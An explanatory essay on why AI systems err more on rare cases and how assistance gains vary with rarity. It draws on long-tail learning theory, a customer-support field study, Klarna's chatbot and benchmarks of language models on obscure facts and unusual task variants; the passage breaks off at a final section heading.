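# AI Assistance on Common and Rare Cases: Where the Gains Come From and Where They Stop

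## What makes a case rare, and why learned systems do worse on it

Most artificial intelligence systems in use today learn from examples rather than following rules written by people. To build a system that can distinguish a harmless mole from a cancer, or answer a customer whose payment has failed, developers collect past cases, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a neural network trained to predict text. Once trained, it can answer questions, write code and use tools.

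The widespread view that AI systems speed up routine work and fail on unusual inputs is vague, and so is the advice that follows from it, to hand over the ordinary cases and keep the odd ones. "Unusual" can mean unusual for the person doing the work, unusual in the data the system learned from, or simply harmful to get wrong, and a case often fits one meaning but not another. A family doctor may meet a certain genetic disorder once in a career although medical journals have described it in hundreds of articles, so it is rare for the doctor but not especially rare in a language model's training text. A company's own expenses form may appear in no training data even though staff fill it in every week. Dosing a common blood thinner is routine on the ward and well covered in textbooks, but a mistake can kill the patient.

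The view also treats two claims as one: that a system's error rate rises as cases get rarer, and that AI helps people less on rarer cases. Learning theory supports the first claim fairly well, under an assumption that is too strong for modern systems. The second claim does not follow from the first.

### Common, rare and absent

The training distribution is the mix of cases a model learned from, including how often each kind occurs. A kind of case can be common in that mix, with thousands of examples, or rare, with a handful or only one. If the training data contained no examples of a kind, a case of that kind is out-of-distribution. A rare case is one that people seldom encounter, that seldom appears in the training data, or both.

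Rare kinds of case matter because there are many of them, and together they make up a sizeable share of all cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats a category like "bird" as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few of these subpopulations are common, but most are rare, and the rare ones form what is called the long tail. Text also has a long tail. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, found that more than half of the distinct words in the first 20,469 words of a sample book occur exactly once.

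How developers can fix the problem depends on whether a kind of case is rare in the training data or absent from it. If they know that a kind is scarcer in the training data than in use, they can multiply the weight of each example by the kind's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the training data, so that one example might count as fifty. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains this correction. It doesn't work if the training data contain no examples of the kind, because the denominator is zero and there are no examples to weight.

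The boundary is hard to find for a large language model, because its training data covers so much of the internet that hardly anyone can say what is missing. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), the researchers avoided this problem by working on a small scale. They trained a model from scratch, character by character, on simple GPT-4-generated stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then tested it on stories with spelling mistakes added.

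The difference between having very few examples of a kind of case and having none may also be small. *PhantomBench* (2026) compares how often eight language models decline to answer questions about common, rare and non-existent concepts. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt type and dataset, the rates for non-existent concepts correlated at 0.755 with the rates for rare ones but only 0.322 with the rates for common ones. This correlation across settings doesn't prove that models treat rare and non-existent concepts alike, but it suggests that a kind with very few examples may be close to absent for practical purposes.

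### When the cases change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Researchers usually classify it by what changes, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the standard definitions. The everyday examples here come from *Dive into Deep Learning*.

- The inputs change (covariate shift). A model learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat; only the pictures look different.
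- The frequencies change (label shift, or prior probability shift). A disease becomes more prevalent, while those who have it show the same symptoms as before.
- The relation between input and answer changes (concept shift). The same soft drink goes by different names in different parts of the United States, so a correct answer in one region is wrong in another.

The type of distribution shift that matters most for rare cases is probably sub-population shift, listed in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), in which the kinds of case stay the same but their proportions change. A kind of case that was one in ten thousand in training could be one in twenty at a specialist clinic, and a system with a good average record may then do badly there.

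The way people collect data can also introduce shift. The textbook describes a startup its authors once advised, which was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had plenty of blood from patients but struggled to recruit healthy older men, so it used university students for comparison. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly and still been nearly useless, because the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else. Older men without the disease are common in medical practice, but they were missing from the training data.

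### Why frequency matters

Training minimises average error. Write p for the share of cases that belong to a kind and r for the error rate on that kind. The average error is then

p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

with one term for every kind. Take a kind that makes up one case in 100,000. A system that gets all of these wrong has an average error only 0.001 percentage points higher than a system that gets all of them right, so fixing that kind barely moves the number that training drives down. Ten thousand such kinds, though, are a tenth of all cases. The sum also has no term for harm. An error that kills a patient counts the same as a misfiled invoice unless the developers deliberately weight it.

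A small weight also slows learning. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) added roughly 10,000 artificial classes of five images each to a standard set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images per digit, so that the rare classes made up half the data. Plain gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers in the direction that reduces the error, made almost no progress on the rare half.

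In a toy version of the problem, each class has one adjustable number. Each training step closes a fraction of the remaining distance between that number and its correct value, and the fraction is proportional to the class's frequency. A class a thousand times rarer therefore needs something like a thousand times as many steps. Developers can't just take bigger steps, because training would become unstable on the most frequent class. Adam, the training method developers commonly use for language models, greatly reduces this slowdown by rescaling the steps.

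Missing examples are a harder problem. Suppose a kind of case has frequency p and the training data consist of n independent examples. Each example has probability 1 − p of not being of that kind, so the data contain none with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. The probability of having no example therefore depends mainly on np, the expected number of examples of that kind. If the kind makes up one case in 100,000, that probability is 90% at n = 10,000 (np = 0.1), 37% at n = 100,000 (np = 1), and 0.005% at n = 1,000,000 (np = 10).

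While working on German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to estimate the probability that the next case will be of a kind missing from the training data, even though nobody knows the frequencies of the missing kinds. The estimate is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the data, divided by n, the number of cases. If 10,000 support tickets include 800 problems that each came up once, then about 8% of future tickets should be of new kinds. On average the estimate is too high by at most 1/n, and *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a short proof of this known result.

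A large share of new cases can be of kinds the learner has never seen, even when the data look ample. In an example from Feldman, there are 50,000 kinds of case, each with a frequency proportional to one over its rank, and the learner gets a sample of 50,000. About 17% of these examples are the only one of their kind in the sample, so by the Good–Turing estimate, roughly one new case in six will be of a kind missing from it.

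A model usually gets an arbitrary fact wrong if the fact is missing from its training data. A person's birthday, for example, can't be inferred from anything else about them, so the model has to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) turns the estimate into a lower bound on error. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a language model fresh from its initial training on text should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The bound holds for models at that stage, but a model that later learns to answer "I don't know" can avoid it by answering fewer questions.

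### How much data it takes to shrink the tail

Hutter worked out how much collecting more data reduces error for about the simplest possible learner, a lookup table. Cases arrive one at a time, and the table stores the right answer for each kind it has seen. It answers correctly when a kind has come up before and makes an error otherwise. The expected error after n examples is therefore the probability that the next case is of a new kind, which is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all kinds, where p is the probability of each kind.

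If there are m kinds and all are equally common, the error falls as e^(−n/m). That is fast: every further 2.3m examples cut it tenfold. A long tail changes the picture. Let the frequency of the kth most common kind fall as k^−(1+a), where a smaller a means a heavier tail. The result then takes three steps:

1. After n examples, the table has entries for most kinds with a frequency above 1/n. These are the kinds up to a rank of about n^(1/(1+a)).
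2. The kinds beyond any rank K together hold a share of all cases that shrinks as K^(−a).
3. Putting the rank from step 1 in place of K gives an error that falls as n^(−a/(1+a)).

With a = 1, the exponent is one half, so cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. With a = 0.1, which is nearer to the word frequencies of ordinary text, the exponent is 1/11, and the same cut takes a hundred billion times as much. This is one reason to expect difficulty in turning a system that is usually right into one that people can rely on without supervision. The early gains come from common kinds of case, and the remaining errors are spread over many kinds that rarely occur.

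Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derives the same curve and notes that it had already appeared in work on debugging, assembly and repair. Novikov interprets the shape of a learning curve as reflecting mainly how often different situations occur, and only secondarily the learner's own properties.

Novikov also asks what mix of training examples developers should choose when they can. For the lookup learner, the common practice of including at least a few examples of everything is a mistake when examples are scarce. If four situations make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of cases in use, the best mix of five training examples leaves out the rarest situation. With ten examples, the rarest situation gets 13.8% of them, nearly three times its share in use, and as the number of examples grows, the best mix approaches equal shares. A developer who has few examples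 and cares only about average performance therefore does best to leave the rare situation out.

### What carries over from one kind to another

All of these results assume that nothing learned on one kind of case carries over to another. Hutter acknowledges this assumption and calls the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning. A lookup table with entries for ten thousand species of bird is no use on the next one, but the main purpose of training a neural network is for what it learns to carry over to similar cases. In other respects the model makes learning look too easy, because it assumes that a single example is enough, that the examples contain no mistakes, and that errors never occur on familiar kinds.

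Languages are useful for measuring how much learning carries over from common cases to rare ones, because some have far more text than others. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) estimated this transfer for every pairing of 38 languages. It compared how much text two models needed to reach the same performance, one trained half on a helper language and half on the target language, and the other trained on the target language alone. In the main comparison of 30 languages, English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 and French for 16. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another.

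Many partner languages did not help, and the effect depended heavily on which partner was used. On a scale where zero means that the partner makes no difference, pairs that share a script averaged −0.23 and pairs that do not averaged −0.39, so the typical partner was somewhat harmful.

When transfer works, it can help rare cases most. In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), researchers added more languages to the later stages of training and tested the models on mathematical reasoning and on calling software tools. Except in the smallest model, adding languages generally improved results or left them unchanged. The gains were largest for languages with little training text and tended to level off for those with plenty, a pattern that a system could not produce just by looking up stored examples.

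Structure shared between kinds may change the learning curve. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, built artificial languages in which layers of rules generate strings of symbols, and gave some of the rules long-tailed frequencies. When networks classified the strings, the error fell at Hutter's rate, but only after a long delay. When they predicted the next symbol, as language models do, the rate depended on the layered structure, and the rule frequencies affected only the local details of the curve.

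So a/(1+a) is unsuitable for forecasting how a chatbot will improve. Other things being equal, fewer examples still mean more errors, but how many more depends on what the rare kind has in common with the frequent ones. A rare verb is easy to learn if it conjugates like a thousand others, whereas no amount of practice on other people's birthdays will help a system learn a stranger's.

### From the system's errors to the help people get

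An error rate measures how a system performs on its own, but its users care about the assistance gain, which is a person's result with AI minus the unaided baseline. That baseline is how well or how fast people do the task without AI. Because the gain also depends on the baseline, an assistant can help more on cases where it is less accurate. Suppose staff solve 95% of common problems alone and 97% with an assistant, a gain of 2 points. On a rare kind of problem, the assistant is much less accurate, with only 60% of its answers right. But staff solve just 30% of these problems alone and 55% with the assistant, a gain of 25 points.

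People also learn from examples, and they have seen few examples of cases that are rare for them, so their unaided performance tends to drop on those cases too. Whether the gain from AI assistance grows or shrinks as cases get rarer depends on whether the person's performance or the system's falls faster. Which one falls faster can vary with how rare the case is. In customer support, the largest gains came on moderately rare problems.

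AI assistance can also make decisions worse. People tend to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias, and someone who has never seen a kind of case before will find it hard to notice the error. A doctor who would have ordered another test may decide against it because the system displays a diagnosis with high confidence.

When the gain is measured in time saved, how long a case takes matters as much as how often it occurs. If 90% of an office's requests take 10 minutes each and the other 10% take 60, the average is 15 minutes, and the rare requests take up 40% of the total time.

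| What AI does | Common request | Rare request | Average | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 min | 60 min | 15 min | – |
| Halves the common requests | 5 min | 60 min | 10.5 min | 30% |
| Removes the common requests | 0 min | 60 min | 6 min | 60% |
| Halves the rare requests | 10 min | 30 min | 12 min | 20% |

The third row is a case of partial automation, in which AI does part of a task and people do the rest. It also shows the most that can be gained from common requests. Once those take no time at all, further improvement on them saves no more time, and the people in the office spend their whole day on requests that take an hour each. Going beyond 60% means helping with the hour-long requests, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the extra accuracy costs.

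## Customer support: the largest gains were on moderately rare problems

Customer support is a convenient setting for studying which cases AI helps with most, because companies store every conversation and a handful of topics make up most of them, while many rarer topics make up the rest. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 human support agents at a large American software company and its contractors while the company introduced an AI assistant. They measured how much the assistant sped up the agents' work and whether the speed-up depended on how common the customer's problem was.

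### The assistant and the agents

The company sells business software to small and medium-sized firms. Its agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat. A chat takes about 40 minutes, and agents spend much of that time working out what is wrong. Each new customer goes to whichever agent is free, so unusual problems are not routed to experts.

The assistant ran on an early model from OpenAI's GPT family, which the developers had trained further on past support chats. They labelled those chats by outcome, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and marked the ones handled by top agents. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's internal documentation. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and could use, edit or ignore them. Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average. The assistant offered nothing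 when it had too little training data for a situation.

The company gave agents access one at a time, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Only two people could run the three-hour training session, and the budget covered a limited number of licences, so colleagues on the same team started at different times. This made a difference-in-differences comparison possible: take the change in an agent's output after getting access, and subtract the change over the same months among agents without it. In symbols,

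y = α + δ + γ + β·A + ε

Here y is the number of problems an agent solves per hour in a given month, α is that agent's usual level, δ is the effect of the month on all agents (such as a busy tax season), and γ is the effect of time in the job. A is 1 if the agent has the assistant and 0 otherwise, β is the gain from the assistant, and ε is whatever is left over.

With AI assistance, agents solved 0.30 more problems per hour, a 15% gain over the starting level of 1.97. They finished each chat 3.7 minutes sooner and handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved and customer satisfaction barely changed.

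The direction of that result is solid, but its exact size is less certain. Managers chose which agents got the assistant first, and other standard methods for analysing a staggered introduction gave gains from 0.22 to 0.58 problems per hour, or 11% to 29%. In the company's earlier small randomised pilot, the 22 agents with the assistant gained 0.20 problems per hour relative to colleagues who didn't have it yet. The slightly different figures of 14% on average and 34% for novices come from the 2023 version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper, which was based on data from 5,179 agents.

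Less skilled and newer agents gained the most, roughly 30%. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction both fell slightly. One plausible reason is that the assistant had learned from agents like them and so had little new to offer. Another is that good agents may have accepted passable suggestions instead of writing better replies themselves. AI can also make experts in other fields less productive, as it did when it slowed down one group of expert programmers.

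Some of the gain may come from agents learning, though the evidence is weak. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. However, these estimates vary a lot from month to month, and chat times in that part of the data were already falling before the agents got access.

### Sorting the chats by topic

Nearly every problem is unfamiliar to a new agent, so the gains among novices are some evidence that AI helps more where people have seen few examples. To test this more directly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Gemini, Google's large language model, to sort the chats into about 50 topics. Payroll and taxes, together with account access, made up half of all chats, and the top 16 topics made up over 90%. Rarer problems included deducting child support from an employee's wages and complying with an international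 tax treaty.

They then put the topics into four groups by frequency and estimated how much the assistant shortened chats in each.

| Topics | Share of chats | Cut in chat time | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll and taxes, account access | 50% | 10.7% | 0.7 points |
| Next 5 topics | 25% | 11.5% | 0.7 points |
| Next 9 topics | 15% | 13.6% | 0.7 points |
| All remaining topics | 10% | 11.8% | 0.8 points |

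These finer estimates come from the paper's appendix. In the main text, the gains are about 10% for the most routine topics, 14% for those between the 75th and 90th percentile of rarity, and 11% for the rarest.

Even a novice knows how to reset a customer's password, so a suggestion adds little on routine problems. On a less common problem, the agent might have to put the customer on hold and search for an answer. The assistant still has plenty of past chats to draw on for these problems, and it can remove that wait by linking to the right document. Agents need the most help on the rarest problems, but the assistant has fewer examples to learn from, so the gain shrinks again.

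Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. Its abstract reports the largest gains on "moderately rare" problems, where agents lack experience but the system still has enough training data. The abstract of the November 2024 draft said "relatively rare" and mentioned only the agents' lack of experience, although the body of the draft already gave both reasons.

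In a second test, the researchers tried to separate topics that were rare for the agent from topics that were rare in the training data. Agents may differ widely in how often they have handled a topic, but the assistant's training data is the same for all of them. The researchers therefore grouped topics by how often each agent had handled them and adjusted for how common the topics were overall. The assistant cut chat time by 10% on the topics an agent had handled most and by about 15% on those the agent had handled least, with steadily larger reductions as the agent's experience fell.

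These results don't fully separate an agent's unfamiliarity with a topic from the topic's overall rarity. The equation in the appendix allows for chats on rare topics being longer or shorter in general, but it doesn't also let the assistant's effect vary with overall frequency. Still, the spread between an agent's familiar and unfamiliar topics is wider than the spread in the table, so overall rarity alone is unlikely to explain it.

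### How solid the rise and fall is

All four estimates in the table are clearly different from zero. The paper doesn't test whether they differ from one another, but the standard errors allow a rough check if we assume the estimates are independent.

- Between the most routine topics and the moderately rare ones, the gap is 2.9 percentage points with a standard error of 1.0. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would turn up about once in 200 tries.
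- Between the moderately rare topics and the rarest, the gap is 1.8 points with a standard error of 1.1. Chance alone would produce that about once in nine tries.
- Between the topics an agent had met least and most, the gap is 4.2 points with a standard error of 1.2, which chance would produce about once in 3,000 tries.

This check may be too strict, because the same agents appear in every group, so the groups' estimates probably move together. It may also be too lenient, because the highest of four noisy estimates tends to stand out more than it should. The data support the rise from common to moderately rare problems fairly well, but the fall for the rarest problems could be noise. A gain that rises and then levels off fits the data almost as well.

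The time saved also varied little with rarity, by less than three percentage points, whereas the gain in problems solved per hour ranged from zero to 36% depending on the agent's skill. Even on the most routine topics, where agents mostly knew the answer already, the assistant saved more than a tenth of the time. Ready-made wording probably explains much of that saving, and it would help on any topic.

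The assistant saved more time in total on the two most common topics than on moderately rare problems, because the common topics came up more often. It saved 4 to 5 minutes on each of the most routine chats, 5 to 6 on each moderately rare one, and about 4 on each of the rarest. For every 100 chats, that adds up to 200 to 250 minutes on the two most common topics, 75 to 90 on the moderately rare ones, and about 40 on the rarest.

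Dividing those minutes by the percentages gives a starting length of around 40 minutes in each of these groups, so the rarer problems don't seem to have taken longer to begin with. That doesn't quite fit the idea that agents were struggling with them. Perhaps the rare problems were simpler, or agents gave up on them sooner.

Shorter chats don't necessarily mean better answers, because a quick wrong answer also shortens a chat. The share of problems solved is available only as a monthly average for each agent and isn't broken down by topic. If the assistant had lowered that share by 5 percentage points on the rarest tenth of chats, the overall share would have fallen by half a point, which is well within the study's margin of error. Customers asked to speak to a manager almost a quarter less often, which is reassuring about quality in general, but that figure isn't broken down by topic either.

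The topic labels add more noise. Three human reviewers sorted 100 of the chats, and all three agreed on only 30. At least two agreed on 75, and Gemini matched the majority in 66% of those. Labeling mistakes distort the estimate for the rarest group most, because common chats far outnumber rare ones. If Gemini had put one in twenty of the most routine chats under the rarest topics, they would make up a quarter of that group and pull its estimate towards the routine figure.

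### Rare, with thousands of examples

The rarest problems in this study are not very rare by the standards of the previous section. The topic analysis covers about 2.1 million chats. The remaining 35 or so topics account for a tenth of those, an average of more than 5,000 chats per topic. The assistant was trained on chats of the same kind, so its training data probably included many examples of most of these topics.

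Topics are also much broader than problems, so a payroll fault that no agent has ever seen still counts as part of the most common topic. The researchers dropped chats that Gemini couldn't place in any topic, and these probably included some of the strangest problems.

The study also doesn't show what happens when a system makes suggestions about problems it has too little data on, because the assistant gave none in those cases. The saving may have been smaller on the rarest topics because suggestions were missing, not because they were bad. If so, the design worked well, since an agent who trusts a bad suggestion could end up worse off than one who gets none.

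The model was also old, as the company introduced the assistant about two years before ChatGPT came out. Current models are trained on far more text, probably including a good deal about tax treaties, even before any training on support chats. Examples therefore probably run out at rarer problems than they did then, and the largest gains may now be on rarer problems too. But a model still has no information about a fault that first appeared in last week's software update unless someone supplies the documentation.

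Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the company's products and the questions about them were fairly stable. Where products change quickly, agents could learn outdated answers from an assistant trained on old chats, an example of the concept shift described earlier.

A model can learn the solution to a new problem only after someone has solved it, and the best agents supply many of the examples. Over time, these agents followed the assistant's suggestions more often, even though their results got slightly worse. If they eventually stop working out their own answers, later versions of the model will have less to learn from. The study found no sign of this during its short run. Agents who joined later, and so got a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as those who joined early.

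### Chatbots that answer without an agent

The findings so far depend on an agent reading the suggestion before the customer does, so a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of the agent's time. When a chatbot answers directly, the customer gets the bad answer and may act on it.

The best problems to automate are also different from the ones where assistance helps agents most. Assistance gains little on a routine question, because the agent would have answered correctly anyway. But a chatbot that answers it correctly saves the agent's whole 40 minutes instead of four or five. On moderately rare problems, the 14% saving came from the assistant and the agent working together, and agents didn't use most of the assistant's suggestions. The study doesn't show that the assistant could have handled those problems alone. So a company could sensibly automate the routine questions and give its agents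 an assistant for the rest.

Klarna, a Swedish firm that lets shoppers pay for purchases later, is a prominent example of a company whose chatbot answers customers directly, without a human agent. According to CX Dive, Klarna announced in February 2024 that its assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average. The company said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents.

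In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost. He said that "what you end up having is lower quality" and promised to invest in human support (Fortune, 2025). Three months earlier, he had said that AI could already do every job that people do.

This reversal was smaller than it sounds. Klarna had never stopped using human agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a test of remote workers who log in when they choose. Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna employed through outside firms, so the plan was largely to swap one group of human agents for another. The chatbot continued to handle two-thirds of inquiries. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first" and would still not replace most employees who left.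 CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* also presents the change as an adjustment to the AI strategy, which seems right.

Klarna has since expanded its use of AI. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (Global Payroll Association, 2025). The article also quotes Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who thought Klarna had "overpivoted" towards AI.

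There is less evidence for 2026. In June, Value The Markets' *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* still described a mix of AI and freelance agents in which AI handled about two-thirds of inquiries, though that may repeat the 2025 figure. On November 17, Klarna opened a separate assistant for shopping, bookings and returns to a small group of users, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*.

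Klarna's published figures don't show whether chatbots manage the common questions and fail on the rare ones. The figures come from the company, which didn't report which inquiries the chatbot handled or where quality fell. Siemiatkowski blamed the focus on cost and didn't single out unusual problems. The two-minute average is also weak evidence about rare problems, since the chats that a chatbot finishes are probably the easier ones. To find out, a company would have to assign customers at random to the chatbot or a person, then compare how many came back with the same problem, topic by topic.

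Klarna promises that customers can always reach a human if they want one. This safeguard works well for someone whose card is still blocked after a chatbot reply that the problem is solved. It is less useful to a customer with an unusual question about a refund or a debt, because they may have no way of knowing that the answer was wrong.

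## Language models: rare facts, unusual versions of familiar tasks, and unsolved mathematics

Even the rarest topics in the customer support study had come up in thousands of past chats. Language models allow a much finer test, because some developers publish their training text, and researchers can count how many documents in it are relevant to a single question. On plain facts, accuracy closely follows that count. On familiar tasks with an unusual twist, frequency also matters, though less for models that reason at length. Yet in 2026 AI also settled famous unsolved mathematical problems, whose answers were not in any training data.

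### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. A program tagged the people, places and things named in each document. For a question about the city where the poet Dante was born, the researchers counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This is only a rough count of the relevant documents. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

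BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

People who were given the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about obscure things aren't simply harder. To test the effect of frequency directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model on a large collection of web pages, picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document for those questions, and trained the model again from scratch. The deletions removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that used to have many documents but barely changed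 on questions that had few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong. This makes it likely that frequency causes the difference, although the experiment compares only many documents with none and doesn't show how accuracy changes in between.

Collecting more text seemed unlikely to help much, because facts that were scarce in one public text collection were also scarce in others. The researchers compared five collections and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Building bigger models looked even less promising. If BLOOM's improvement with size followed the same trend, matching people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents would take more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times BLOOM's size.

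### Facts that models have stored but can't recall

That forecast now looks too pessimistic, partly because it treated every wrong answer as a missing fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated storage from recall. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counts as having stored a fact if it can supply the missing name when given the article's text up to that point. It counts as knowing the fact if it can answer four differently worded questions about it, such as two asking where the band Oasis played its first gig and two asking which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club.

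The best models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they couldn't recall 25–33% of them. Storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. When the models wrote out intermediate steps before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly.

A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. This difference in strictness inflates the gap between storage and recall. The comparison between popular and obscure facts is more reliable because both kinds went through the same tests. But even the obscure facts here each have a sentence in Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour when they choose training text. A model may not have stored rarer facts at all, such as a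 birthday mentioned once on a single web page or anything in a company's private files.

The gap is about as wide in longer answers. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) measured how much of what a model writes about a subject is true, and GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 on well-known subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on obscure ones.

Models go wrong on obscure subjects in different ways, though. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the share of a model's statements that were correct and the share of the known facts that it produced. On the most obscure subjects, 69% of GPT-5.4's statements were correct, compared with 62% on the most popular, but it produced only 34% of the known facts, compared with 47% on the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open model, did worse on obscure subjects by both measures. So someone who asks GPT-5.4 about a minor historical figure may get an answer that is less complete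 but no less accurate.

### The same task with an unusual number in it

A model has to get a fact from some source, but it should be able to apply a procedure to any input. A shift cipher encodes a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and decoding moves the letters back. The logic is equally easy for shifts of 12 and 13, but a shift of 13 is a long-standing internet convention and appears in online text over 100 times more often.

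In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same sentence in both the 13-place and 12-place ciphers. It decoded the 13-place version perfectly, but for the 12-place version it returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", a fluent sentence almost unrelated to the message. GPT-4 showed the same weakness in arithmetic. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no particular use, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

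Either the task or its answer can be rare. A model trained to predict text tends to produce probable text, even when the task has only one correct answer. GPT-4 could reverse a list of words almost every time when the result was an ordinary sentence, but only about half the time when it was an unlikely string of words.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of these tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show …*, 2024). The table shows some results from both studies.

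| Model | Task | What is rare | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Translating into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| GPT-4 | Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | Decoding a shift cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| o1 | Forming acronyms | Using second letters, not first | 100% | 99.9% |
| o1 | Decoding a shift cipher | The answer | 92% | 47% |

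o1 did about as well on rare versions of five tasks as on the common versions, partly because the tests had become too easy to show a difference. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 was again clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also still had trouble with improbable answers. On ciphers, the accuracy gap between probable and improbable answers was at least as wide, in percentage points, for o1 as for GPT-4.

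A model can also be equally accurate on two versions of a task but need more computation for one of them. o1 was nearly perfect at forming acronyms from either first or second letters, but it generated far more tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) when it had to use second letters. Reasoning had replaced a difference in accuracy with a difference in the number of tokens, which for most users is a good trade.

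Later reasoning models still made mistakes on ciphers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) used random letters, so that no correct answer was a likely string of text. DeepSeek's R1 decoded them, but when it had to encode one short phrase, all five of its attempts were wrong by a letter or two. QwQ-32B, a smaller model, repeatedly flagged its decoded text as possibly wrong because it looked like nonsense, and often reached the length limit without giving a final answer.

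### Rare cases that look like common ones

Models have more trouble with a rare case when it closely resembles a common one with a different answer than when it looks unusual. Suppose someone lives a short walk from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive there. Walking is sensible for nearly every other nearby destination, but the car has to be at the car wash to get washed. In *BrainBench* (2026), models averaged 40% on questions with this kind of hidden physical constraint because they didn't use relevant knowledge they had.

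Several groups have made unusual versions of familiar tasks by editing famous puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models. The best were close to perfect on the original puzzles but did much worse on the edited versions, where they often repeated the old solution. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning helped but didn't eliminate the difference.

Puzzle writers for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) were told to check that large models still got an edited puzzle wrong, and to try another edit if the models got it right. Puzzles selected this way can show that the failure exists, but the failure rates on them can't show how often an ordinary user will run into it.

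The problem persisted in late 2026. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined how open models reason about interactive visual puzzles of the kind websites use to keep out bots. When a model failed, the mistake usually appeared in the first few steps, and more than four fifths of the reasoning then built on it. The mistake was often an assumption, unsupported by anything on the screen, about how such puzzles normally work. Even models that worked out the correct solution usually went back to their first answer. The open models were chosen partly because they reason at great length, so the strongest closed models may do better.

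How much of the old gap between common and rare cases remains depends on the task. On factual questions, the gap between well-known and obscure subjects appears to be about 25 points in the 2026 figures for models at the level of GPT-5. On simple procedures, the gap has nearly closed, but it reopens as the work gets harder. It is still large on puzzles designed to expose it, in which a rare case looks like a common one.

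### Looking things up, running code and thinking longer

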